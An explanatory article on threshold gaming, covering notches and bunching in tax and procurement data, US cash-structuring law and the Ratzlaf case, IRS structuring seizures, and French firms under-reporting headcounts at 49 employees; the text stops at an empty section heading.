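# Threshold gaming and salami tactics: how harms are kept just below the trigger for a response

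## How a published threshold changes behaviour near it

Threshold gaming means arranging conduct, or the records of it, to stay below the level at which a rule applies while still doing most of what the rule is meant to catch. It occurs in tax, public purchasing, pollution control, labour law and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence. Salami tactics are a similar practice in politics, in which a state or faction achieves a large objective through a series of steps, each too small to provoke the response that the whole would.

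Threshold gaming and salami tactics both depend on a threshold, a stated value of some measure at which a rule begins to apply. A threshold is also a trigger when crossing it sets off a response, such as a report, an inspection, a pause or retaliation.

### Why rules have lines in them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to anyone whose measured quantity exceeds a fixed value. Some thresholds exempt small organisations. For example, federal labour law excuses American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties. Other thresholds focus scrutiny on a few large organisations, as when the Federal Reserve supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely.

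As Kaplow (2017) notes in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, the usual argument for exempting small firms is that compliance has economies of scale. Filling in the same form costs a firm of ten people proportionally more than a firm of ten thousand. Thresholds also have administrative advantages. Slemrod (2013) points out in *Buenas notches*, a survey of lines in tax law, that a line confines disputes to the cases near it, although it raises the stakes for those cases. A number is also more predictable than a phrase like "unreasonable risk". An AI developer can estimate a training run's computing use before starting it and prepare for whatever duties follow.

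The drawback is that the number is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm the rule-maker cares about. Under the US Clean Air Act, for example, a factory normally becomes a "major source", with tighter standards and more frequent permit renewals, when its potential to emit a pollutant reaches 100 tons a year. Consultants and officials estimate this potential from the plant's design, its control equipment and any limit on its operating hours. In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) assembled these estimates for 46,348 plants in nine states. Plants near the threshold actually emitted only about a fifth of their estimated potential.

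Officials use such a distant proxy because they need a figure when they issue the permit, before a new plant has emitted anything. *The California Report* describes the same problem for AI, where a regulator can learn the computing budget early but can learn a model's effects on the world only after its release. Rule-makers who need a figure earlier tend to have to use one that measures the harm less directly.

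### The notch

A threshold changes behaviour most when crossing it brings a jump in cost or duty rather than a gradual rise. Economists call this jump a notch. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of research on such jumps, contrasts it with a kink, where the slope of a person's choice set changes but its level does not.

Suppose a firm earns 1 for each unit of its size and owes a fixed 10 once its size reaches 100. It keeps 99.9 at a size of 99.9, but only 90 at 100 and 99 at 109. It doesn't keep 100 until its size reaches 110. Any size from 100 to just under 110 leaves the firm worse off than stopping just short of 100, so a firm that understands this and can choose its size freely would not settle in that range.

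Now suppose that firms have different markets, so that one could grow to 95, another to 104 and another to 130. The rule doesn't affect the firm that stops at 95. The firm with room for 130 pays the 10 and keeps 120. But the firm with room for 104 would keep only 94 if it grew to its full size, so it stops just below 100. Every other firm that could have grown to between 100 and 110 does the same, which leaves a gap just above the threshold and a cluster just below it.

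The width of the empty range depends on the lump sum and the gain from growing. If the firm earned 0.5 per unit instead of 1, it would have to reach 120 before crossing the threshold left it better off. A kink creates no such range. If the original firm paid 0.1 on each unit beyond 100, with no lump sum, it would keep 100.9 at 101 units, so it would still gain by growing.

Real schedules can be much steeper than the invented one. Slemrod describes an American tax credit for retirement saving under which a married couple with an income of $30,000 got back half of up to $2,000 in deposits, while a couple with $30,001 got back a fifth. The extra dollar of income could cost a couple $600.

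Some people stay in the empty range, however. Slemrod reports that Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found many taxpayers there when they studied Pakistani income-tax records. The self-employed responded strongly to the notches, but most wage earners did not, which Kleven and Waseem attribute to the difficulty of adjusting. A weak response to a threshold may therefore mean only that people find it hard to adjust.

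### Bunching, and what it proves

A notch shows up in data as bunching, which means there are more cases just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would have. Researchers usually measure this by fitting a curve to the cases further away and counting how many cases near the threshold exceed what the curve predicts.

A spike just below a threshold is weak evidence of gaming on its own, because thresholds are often round numbers and people favour round numbers anyway. Data from Colombia help separate the two explanations. Public bodies there may use a quick procedure for small purchases, with a five-day invitation and an award to the lowest price. The law ties the limit for this procedure to the minimum wage, so its value in pesos changes every January. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, examined about half a million competitive purchases and found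 49,631 more just under the limit than a smooth curve would predict. This excess made up 86% of all purchases within five per cent below the limit, and the spike moved when the limit did. Consulting contracts provided a check at a higher threshold, above which most purchases require an open tender. Buyers must run the same contest for consultants whatever the contract's value, and these contracts showed no spike there.

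More precise measurement can make cases look more crowded around a threshold even if nobody has changed their behaviour. Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) separates this effect from real movement, using a computer simulation in which each market has 80 artificial firms that learn by trial and error. Changing from a vague rule to a machine-readable one raised the share of firms that appeared to be just inside the threshold from 28.1% to 40.3%, while the share that were actually there rose only from 36.7% to 41.1%. The costs and harms in the simulation are assumptions, so these figures describe no actual industry, but the distinction matters whenever a regulator improves its data and then finds many cases near a threshold.

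### Four ways of staying under

Someone who wants to stay below a threshold can reduce the activity itself, split it, redesign it so that more of it goes unmeasured, or misreport it. These options have very different effects on the harm.

Reducing the activity is the response most often acceptable to a rule-maker. In Kaplow's model, some firms cut their output to the exempt level, which removes some harm. But exempt output tends to cause more harm per unit. Suppose a regulated plant would make 120 units, each causing harm of 1, for a total of 120. If it shrinks to an exempt 99 units, drops its controls, and harm per unit rises to 1.1, the total falls to about 109. If harm per unit rises to 2, the total is 198 and the threshold has made things worse. Kaplow finds that the incentive to shrink can be either too weak or too strong from society's point of view.

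Splitting something into parts that each fall below a threshold does not change the total. Jerusalem's property tax used to charge a higher rate per square metre on flats of more than 120 square metres, and Slemrod repeats a local story that some buyers took two adjoining flats below the limit and knocked down the wall between them. The story is anecdotal, and splitting may be easier to suspect than to find. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for it by counting, for each small purchase, the same public body's other purchases of similar products within 45 days. Purchases just under the threshold were no more likely to have such a match than purchases far below it. They were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have one from the same supplier, on a base of 2%. At least by this measure, splitting explains little of the Colombian spike.

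Splitting an activity into parts that each stay below the threshold defeats the rule entirely when the harm depends on the total. It may not do so when the danger comes from concentration, because two small chemical stores a long way apart are safer than one big one.

Manufacturers can exploit the gap between the proxy and the harm by redesigning their products. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, Slemrod recounts, manufacturers brought out a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars more heavily than panel trucks and soon had panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered back seats. The response is better measured in Japan, where fuel-economy targets loosen in steps as a vehicle gets heavier, so a carmaker gains by crossing a threshold rather than staying below it. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based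 Regulation*, estimate that carmakers responded by adding weight to 10% of Japanese vehicles, by 110 kilograms on average. The extra weight increases fuel use, which the rule was meant to reduce.

AI law has a similar gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes that set a threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. None of them attaches a duty to inference, the computing a model does when it answers, although a developer can also raise a model's abilities by using more compute at that stage.

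Misreporting changes only the record. The clearest measurement of it again comes from a threshold that firms wanted to reach, the level of research spending above which companies in China qualified for a tax cut. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* estimates that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending firms reported.

Some conduct does not fit neatly under any of the four. Colombian law lets a public body enlarge a contract after award by up to half its initial value. Of the purchases that buyers had kept just under the open-tender threshold, 46.2% ended up above it. Whether or not the stated values were honest when they were set, these purchases had already avoided the open tender and much of the competition that comes with it. They drew 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 for purchases just over the threshold.

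### Gaming, compliance and accumulation

Staying below a threshold is gaming only if it runs against the law's intent. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) set the same condition for what legal scholars call "avoision", conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Avoision must also comply with the letter of the law and benefit the actor. Threshold gaming is a broader term because it also covers false records. An actor that stays below the threshold by giving up the harm is complying, even if its only motive was to escape the paperwork.

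Emissions records can fail to distinguish a plant that pollutes less from one that has only changed its permit. Two factories might each have a potential to emit of 110 tons. One installs a filter that removes 15 tons. The other accepts a legal cap on operating hours that it never intended to reach, so its actual emissions don't change. Both are now recorded at 95 tons. Ozaltun and colleagues find a marked cluster of real plants just under 100 tons, and enforcement is markedly heavier above that line, which gives plants a clear motive to stay below it. It is harder to tell how much of the clustering comes from lower emissions and how much from permit drafting, and their results are still preliminary.

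Accumulating harm is a separate problem, in which many events that are each below the trigger add up to a large harm, even if nobody is gaming the threshold. A thousand workshops that emit 5 tons each emit 5,000 tons in total, though each is far below a 100-ton threshold. Regulators would find no bunching just below the threshold, and enforcing it more strictly would achieve nothing. Kaplow cites China's decision in 2015 to close small businesses that caused a vastly disproportionate share of water pollution. Small firms can end up with such a share partly because they are exempt, and partly because the exemption draws harmful work towards them. That second effect makes accumulation slightly harder to distinguish from gaming, since a whole industry can move below a threshold without any single firm deliberately staying under it.

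### When the enforcer has to decide

A tax office or a procurement law applies a duty automatically to anyone who crosses the line, so the person subject to it needs to know only the number. Other enforcers must decide each time whether a response is worthwhile. A government that has warned a rival away from a disputed reef, for example, may not want a naval confrontation over one new hut. The threshold that counts is then the point at which the government would really act, which the rival can only guess at and may test with small steps. Salami tactics belong to this second kind of case, where bunching estimates are of little use because nobody has published the line.

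A regulator who watches and revises the rule falls somewhere in between. In He's simulation, a regulator that adjusted the threshold and the audit rate whenever harm or crowding increased lowered consumer harm slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale, but left the share of firms near the threshold almost unchanged. Combining random variation in audits with a direct check on harm lowered it further, to 0.177, for the same audit budget. That result depends on the regulator being able to observe harm reasonably well, and regulators usually rely on a proxy because harm is hard to observe.

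Four questions apply to any threshold. What did the rule-maker measure, and how far was it from the harm? How did people stay under the threshold? Is the evidence that they did so a spike in the records, a court finding or only a story? What did the rule-maker do next? A change in the rule can provide the best evidence. After Chile abolished one of its procurement cutoffs in 2024, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching at the old cutoff.

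## Cash deposits kept under $10,000

Unlike Chile, the United States has kept its cutoff for cash. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and Congress has made it a crime to stay under that amount to avoid the report.

### What the bank must report

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, the bank must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports for investigators. Filing one doesn't mean the bank suspects anything. The amount of cash is only a loose proxy for money laundering or tax evasion, since many restaurants and scrap dealers handle that much lawfully.

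Only the bank has to report. The Treasury could have put the same duty on customers but chose not to, as the Supreme Court noted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). A customer who splits a deposit therefore does not break any reporting duty of their own, so splitting has to be dealt with in some other way.

An aggregation rule partly addresses deposit splitting by adding related transactions together before comparing the total with the threshold. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), treats a bank and all its domestic branches as one institution. In the wording FinCEN quotes, the bank must combine cash transactions when it "has knowledge" that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and the total paid in, or the total taken out, exceeds $10,000 in one business day. FindLaw's fuller text, *§ 31.1010.313 Aggregation*, counts cash deposited at night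 or over a weekend towards the next business day.

A customer who deposits $6,000 in cash in the morning and $5,000 at another branch in the afternoon has made an $11,000 deposit, and the bank must report it if it knows that both amounts came from the same person. The rule doesn't apply if the second deposit comes a day later. Deposits at two unconnected banks aren't combined either, since neither bank knows about the other's. Legislators who write laws that count an AI model's training compute must similarly decide which parts to add together.

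### The ban on structuring

Before 1986, courts in several federal circuits did not regard splitting cash to avoid a report as a crime. The Department of Justice's *Structuring* describes this as a problem for prosecutions of drug-money launderers. Congress responded in October 1986 by banning the practice, known as structuring. The ban, now section 5324 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, took effect the following January.

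The ban on structuring covers cases that aggregation misses. The FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, defines structuring as conducting cash transactions "in any amount", at one or more institutions and on one or more days, to evade the report. A person can therefore structure without exceeding $10,000 at any one bank in a day. Banks do not add together deposits from different days, but FinCEN confirmed in a 2005 ruling, *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, that a customer who spreads them out to avoid the report is still structuring.

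This makes section 5324 an anti-avoidance rule, under which staying below the number is not a complete defence. Two shopkeepers might each deposit $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Wednesday. If one is banking each day's takings and the other has divided $19,000 to avoid a report, only the second has committed a crime, although their bank statements look the same. Dividing the money for that purpose is a crime even if it was earned legally. According to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was breaking another law at the same time or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

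### Ratzlaf and the meaning of "willfully"

When a rule depends on a person's purpose, courts must also decide how much that person had to know. Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, in October 1988, and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official there told him that the casino had to report any cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. Banks also had to report cash above $10,000, so he bought cheques for less than that, each from a different bank. According to the dissenting justices, he and his wife also tried to buy one cheque each at some banks, but cancelled when they learned that the bank would have to file a report.

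The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew about the banks' reporting duty and meant to evade it, but not that he knew splitting the money was illegal. The jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four in January 1994.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, read "willfully" as requiring proof that the defendant knew structuring was unlawful. One section of the Act banned structuring "for the purpose of evading" a report, and another set criminal penalties for a person "willfully violating" the Act. If "willfully" meant only that the person had acted to evade a report, she reasoned, the word added nothing, because the ban already required that purpose. Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the dissenters that the penalty section also covered other reporting duties, some of which had no state of mind written into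 them. Since "willfully" supplied one for those duties, he argued, the Court did not need to give the word an extra meaning in structuring cases.

The justices also disagreed about whether an ordinary person would realise that structuring was wrong. Ginsburg imagined a small business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of taking over $10,000 once, to lower her risk of a tax audit. Others might split their deposits because they fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide money from a former spouse. She cited an 1873 case about a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court accepted that a man could lawfully pay a $20 debt with two $10 cheques. Blackmun answered that anyone who splits tens of thousands of dollars to keep a bank from reporting the money already knows that the law regulates such transactions.

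Blackmun's argument fits Ratzlaf well, since staff at the casino and the banks had told him about the reports. It fits the business owner less well, because she might know that a form exists and think avoiding it is no worse than avoiding any other paperwork. The Treasury had considered making banks warn customers about the ban, but it withdrew the proposal in 1989.

The decision caused immediate trouble for prosecutors. In completed investigations, agents had generally not collected evidence that the defendant knew structuring was a crime, and the Department of Justice records that many pending cases had to be dismissed. People already convicted also petitioned the courts. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring effective 23 September 1994, about eight months after the ruling. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant knew about the bank's reporting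 duty and meant to evade it, but not that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

### Two stacks of $10,000

Purpose is still hard to prove from bank records alone. FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring; No Connection to Criminal Activity Alleged* describes one of the clearer examples, involving the owner of a limousine business. Over five months in 2007, he made about 15 cash deposits, totaling about $140,000, into a personal and a business account at one bank. All but two were between $9,000 and $9,900, and none reached $10,000.

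On one visit he handed a teller two stacks of $10,000, one for each account. After the teller began to fill in a currency transaction report, he took back $100 from each stack, and in the end he deposited only $9,900.

The bank has to report only amounts above $10,000, so neither stack required a report by itself. Presumably the teller started the form because the two stacks totaled $20,000. Removing $100 from each left $19,800, which would still have required a report if he had deposited it all that day. But removing the money was strong evidence against him. He had watched the teller start the form, so he knew of the bank's duty, and his reaction showed that he wanted to avoid the report.

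A federal judge convicted him in 2009 for that transaction and acquitted him on another structuring count. Prosecutors did not allege that the money came from crime, but his assistant told investigators that the business didn't generate that much cash, so the money's source remained unexplained.

A jury reached a similar result in a case described in FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* (2010). The defendant held back part of a deposit at one branch and deposited it at another less than an hour later. The jury convicted him for that day's two transactions but not on a count alleging structuring over several days. Two cases can't show how courts usually decide, but in both, the conviction depended on a single episode that revealed the person's purpose. A run of deposits just under $10,000 is a small-scale version of bunching, and its cause is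 just as uncertain.

### Suspicious activity reports

A $9,900 cash deposit doesn't require a currency transaction report, but the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report. Banks must file one on transactions totaling at least $5,000 if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the reporting rules. The FFIEC lists structuring among the suspected crimes most often reported this way.

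This second trigger is much less predictable than the first. A customer can know in advance whether a deposit exceeds $10,000, but can't be sure what a teller will find suspicious or a monitoring program will flag. That makes the rule harder to game, but it also means an innocent customer can't be certain of avoiding suspicion, and a bank has to decide how much suspicion is enough. A bank that worries about being criticized for missing something has a reason to report every deposit near the threshold.

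Regulators have tried to discourage that habit. The FFIEC manual tells examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on a Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should look at the customer's history first. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators said in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* that a transaction, or a series of them, at or near $10,000 is not enough by itself to require a report. They added that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file.

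The guidance did not change the law, and banks may still use automated monitoring if they tailor it suitably. How much the guidance reduces precautionary reporting will probably depend on whether examiners stop questioning banks about reports they didn't file.

### Seizures from lawful businesses

The drawbacks of punishing behaviour near a threshold became clearest when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began taking money from people it suspected of structuring. It often used civil forfeiture, which allows the government to keep property without convicting the owner of a crime. To get a seizure warrant, agents had to show a judge probable cause, and they relied mainly on the pattern of transactions.

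The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined these cases in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). Its auditors randomly sampled 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main basis for a civil seizure. They excluded five that did not belong in the sample and 23 in which they could not establish the source of the money. In 252 of the remaining 278, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or served any illegal activity apart from the alleged structuring. Of those 252 cases, 210 involved businesses, and the IRS established tax violations in 21. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million, an average of about $74,000 a case.

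The sample contained only cases in which structuring was the main basis for the seizure, and investigators with good evidence of drug dealing would often have had another basis available. The 91% figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten people who structure deposits have lawful money. A lack of evidence that the money came from crime also doesn't prove it was clean, and TIGTA itself thought that many of the patterns might indicate tax avoidance.

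In 141 of the 229 interviews that TIGTA reviewed, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions under $10,000 on purpose. Like the business owner whom Ginsburg imagined in 1994, these owners had probably done what the statute banned, but the IRS could not link most of them to the crimes that the reports are meant to uncover.

In other cases, even the evidence of structuring was weaker. Owners in 54 investigations gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could carry. In 43 of these, the auditors found no sign that agents had considered the explanation. Of 235 files showing the grounds for seizure, 68 listed some transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. In 87 of the files, the bank had added up same-day transactions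 and filed a report anyway, so the government already had the information the customer was supposedly hiding.

In 210 of the 229 cases, agents interviewed the owner only after seizing the money, so the judge who signed the warrant had not heard the owner's side. Of the 252 cases involving lawful money, only one was decided by a judge, and the owner won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Police forces that helped with a case could receive up to 80% of the proceeds, which gave them a financial interest in pursuing more cases. State and local agencies were approved to receive $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases between 2012 and 2015.

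Richard Weber, then head of criminal investigation at the IRS, replied that his division had never violated the structuring laws, which do not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). He was right about the statute, and TIGTA did not dispute it. TIGTA objected that the IRS's own manual described seizure as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises, while agents had mostly been using it for other purposes.

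The IRS had already changed its policy before the audit. In October 2014 it stopped seizing lawful money for structuring alone, unless exceptional circumstances justified it and a senior official approved. Investigations leading to civil seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 in 2015. They had already declined from 241 in 2012, so the new policy may not explain the whole drop, but the fall in 2015 was far steeper. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015, and in 2016 the IRS began writing to former owners to explain how to ask for their money back.

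Officials could have reversed these policies later. The RESPECT Act, a bill described in Money Laundering News (2017), sought to put the limit on the IRS into law, and Congress did so in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. Congress did not change the ban itself, so a person can still face prosecution for structuring lawful money.

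### Inflation and the fixed figure

The $10,000 threshold has stayed the same for about five decades, although $10,000 in 1970 bought about as much as nearly $80,000 did in 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). The rule once applied to unusual sums but now covers amounts as ordinary as the price of a used car, so far more people with lawful cash have a reason to notice the threshold.

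Financial institutions filed about 20.8 million currency transaction reports and about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a June 2026 letter summarised by Orrick (2026), a group of House Republicans put the annual cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion across the financial sector. That figure covers all of the Act's requirements, so it isn't an estimate of what a higher cash threshold would save.

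Bills in both houses of Congress would raise the $10,000 cash threshold. The House bill would raise it to $30,000 and the main threshold for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000, with regular adjustments for inflation, according to PolicySoup's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*. Its sponsor, Barry Loudermilk, argues that the old cash threshold now covers huge numbers of common transactions, in his office's statement *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). A House committee approved the bill by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026, and it has been on the House calendar since March, according to FastDemocracy's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act contains the same amounts and would require the Treasury to adjust them every five years, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

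The Treasury could also act without a new law, since it set the original figure by regulation. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that senior officials might raise the thresholds, though a related rule proposal did not include the change. Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML* (2026) that members of both parties had pressed her on the change.

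Even a $30,000 threshold would restore less than half of the original value. Still, someone who sold a truck for $15,000 would no longer have a reason to split the deposit, and fewer lawful businesses would make deposits near the threshold. But investigators would lose the routine reports on transactions between $10,000 and $30,000. They could also lose some warnings about structuring, because banks would no longer have to report suspicious deposits totalling $8,000.

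Raising the reporting threshold to, say, $30,000 would also give researchers a test like the one Colombia's moving purchase limit provided. If American deposits just under $10,000 then became less common and a new cluster appeared just under $30,000, researchers could much more easily estimate how many of the earlier deposits had been attempts to avoid the report.

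## French firms that stop at 49 employees

French firms with just under 50 employees are easier to study than American deposits just under $10,000, because researchers can compare the number of employees a firm declares in its tax return with the number they calculate from social security records.

Many duties under French labour law begin at 50 employees, and far more firms report 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns. Economists have used that gap to estimate what the duties cost the French economy. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than 3% of GDP and depend heavily on whether the reported headcounts are accurate.

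### The duties and the drop

Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation*, list the main duties in the 1990s. A firm with 50 employees had to set up a works council, an elected body that advises on economic matters and runs social activities for staff. It had to give the council office space and a subsidy worth 0.2% of payroll. It also had to form a health and safety committee and follow a special legal procedure to dismiss ten or more workers for economic reasons. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, add a compulsory profit-sharing plan and detailed monthly reports on employment contracts.

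In tax data for 1994 to 2000, Gourio and Roys counted 9,916 entries for firms with 49 employees, 4,140 for firms with 50 and 3,097 for firms with 51, adding the years together. Rounding can't explain the drop after 49, since an employer who rounded would write 50. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. Some 34% of them had the same number a year later, compared with 17% of firms with 40 employees and 11% of firms with 59.

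### How to estimate bunching

The number of firms normally falls as size increases, so a drop at 50 employees doesn't by itself show how many firms the threshold has held back. Researchers usually estimate this by fitting a curve to the number of firms at each size, as Miglino and Roma do in *The Costs of Firm Growth* for the main Italian rules that depend on a firm's size.

Suppose a country has 1,000 firms with 40 employees and 20 fewer firms for each additional employee, except close to a threshold at 50. A researcher leaves out sizes 47 to 52, where the threshold may have altered the counts, and fits a curve, in this case a straight line, to the counts at the other sizes. Extending the line across the gap gives the expected number of firms at each missing size, which the researcher subtracts from the actual number.

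| Employees | Expected firms | Actual firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 860 | 900 | +40 |
| 48 | 840 | 960 | +120 |
| 49 | 820 | 1,120 | +300 |
| 50 | 800 | 540 | −260 |
| 51 | 780 | 640 | −140 |
| 52 | 760 | 700 | −60 |

There are 460 more firms below the threshold than the 2,520 expected, an excess of 18%. The shortfall above it is also 460, which fits the idea that these firms stayed below 50 employees instead of growing a little further.

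The estimated excess depends partly on how many sizes the researcher leaves out when fitting the curve. If size 47 stayed in, its 40 extra firms would pull the curve up slightly and make the excess look smaller. Leaving out more sizes avoids this, but then more of the curve is guesswork.

The researcher then repeats the calculation at placebo cutoffs, sizes where no rule begins. If an excess of 18% also appears below 37 or 63 employees, the one below 50 is little evidence that the rules caused it. Miglino and Roma made this comparison at every whole number from 5 to 1,000 employees, using Italian data for 2022. Italian companies must appoint a board of statutory auditors at 20 employees. The excess below that threshold was 13%, but about a quarter of the other cutoffs had a larger one. The comparison is rather strict, since it includes sizes such as 700 employees, where there are so few firms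 that chance alone can produce a high percentage. Still, they found no excess below 50 employees, although several Italian duties begin there too.

The response to a revenue threshold was much clearer. Self-employed Italians lost a favourable flat tax when their revenue passed €65,000, and the excess below that figure was 29%, larger than at 99.9% of the other revenue cutoffs. The weaker response to the staff threshold, like that of the wage earners in Pakistan, may reflect difficulty in adjusting. Miglino and Roma suggest that firms may find it harder to change their staff than to manipulate their revenue.

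This method doesn't suit the French tax returns well, because the number of firms falls at 50 employees and stays low, with no obvious recovery. In the invented example, the shortfall ends at 52 employees, so the researcher can fit the curve to undisturbed sizes on both sides. Economists who wanted to know what the French duties cost had to build models of how firms grow.

### Two estimates of the cost

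Gourio and Roys set out to explain why thousands of entries show exactly 50 employees, a size firms should avoid if crossing the threshold is costly every year. They proposed that much of the cost comes only once, when a manager learns the rules, consults lawyers and accountants, and sets up the committees. A firm that has already done so has little reason to avoid 50 employees in later years.

Gourio and Roys tested this by looking at firms that had once employed more than 55 people. Among these, 1.47 times as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. Among all firms, the ratio was 2.40. They fitted their model to both groups to separate the one-off cost from the yearly one. They estimate that the duties cost a firm about one year of an average employee's salary when it first reaches 50, plus a payroll tax of 0.04% from then on. Abolishing the duties would raise output by 0.27% if the number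 of firms stayed the same, and by 0.02 to 0.03% if it could change.

Garicano and colleagues reached a much higher figure by using the whole range of firm sizes. These sizes roughly follow a power law, so on a graph with logarithmic scales the number of firms falls along a straight line as size increases. If the duties cost every firm above the threshold the same fixed sum, firms would cluster at 49 and avoid the sizes just above, but the line would return to about its old height at larger sizes, because a fixed sum matters little to a large firm. If the duties added to the cost of every worker, all firms above the threshold would hire fewer people and the line would stay lower.

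French tax returns show fewer firms with 50 or more employees than the pattern among smaller firms would predict. Garicano and colleagues calculate that the legal duties that start at 50 employees are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour in firms above the threshold.

The loss to the whole economy depends on whether wages can fall. Firms above the threshold want fewer workers, and if wages fall, smaller firms can hire more. If the minimum wage and collective agreements keep wages up, some workers become unemployed instead. Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 1.3% of GDP if wages could fall freely and 3.4% with the partly rigid wages they consider realistic for France. Workers lose most, while small firms gain from cheaper labour. An earlier draft (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2013) put the loss below 1% with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones.

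Gourio and Roys let wages adjust, so their estimate of 0.27% is best compared with the 1.3%. The two estimates still differ about fivefold, even though both teams worked mainly from the same kind of tax data.

### The number on the tax return

Both teams assumed that the declared number of employees was roughly right. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) checked this in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Employers report the number in an annex to their tax return, as an average of headcounts at the end of each quarter. The tax office generally doesn't use the figure to calculate tax and doesn't verify it, so employers risk little by reporting a false one.

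Employers also report each employee's pay and hours to the social security system, which uses them to calculate pensions and other benefits, so it is hard to leave a worker out. When Askenazy and colleagues used these records for 2002 to 2015 to recalculate each firm's headcount under the tax return's definition, the peak at 49 disappeared.

Errors in the rebuilt figures are unlikely to have blurred a real peak, given the pattern of differences between declared and rebuilt sizes. The share of firms declaring exactly one employee too few jumped when the rebuilt size reached 50. The share declaring two too few jumped at 51, and three too few at 52. In each case the false figure was 49. Smaller jumps of the same kind continued to more than 20 employees above the threshold. Random errors should also have produced a jump at 48 in the share of firms declaring one employee too many, but there wasn't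 one.

Some of the understatement was accidental. About half of firms declared too few employees even at sizes where they had nothing to gain, perhaps because they forgot trainees or lost track of quarterly headcounts. The evidence of gaming is that this share rose to about 70% near 50 employees.

What firms gained by understating this number is less obvious, because the law doesn't use it to decide which firms need a works council. For most of this period, firms needed one once they had reached 50 full-time equivalents for 12 months in three years, with two half-time workers counting as one. But the declared number had a large effect in practice. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared size reached 50, but didn't jump when the reconstructed number of full-time equivalents reached 50. More than half of the firms with around 70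 full-time equivalents had sent the authorities no report of a council election. Profit-sharing followed the same pattern.

Askenazy and colleagues think this happens because outsiders can easily see only one of the two numbers. Firms file their declared size with the commercial courts, where anyone can look it up. Calculating the legal number requires details of contracts and hours that only the employer holds. A works council could appoint an auditor to see those details, but workers trying to find out whether they were entitled to a council didn't have one yet. Labour inspectors could also ask for the data, but the researchers found no sign in thousands of pages of the inspectorate's reports that it checked firm sizes.

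A dispute over profit-sharing for 2005 shows how hard it is to establish a firm's legal headcount. The works council's auditor calculated that the firm had 50.31 employees in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. Their figures were similarly close for two other months. France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures in June 2017, about twelve years after the workers should have had a profit-sharing plan.

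### How much of the cost remains

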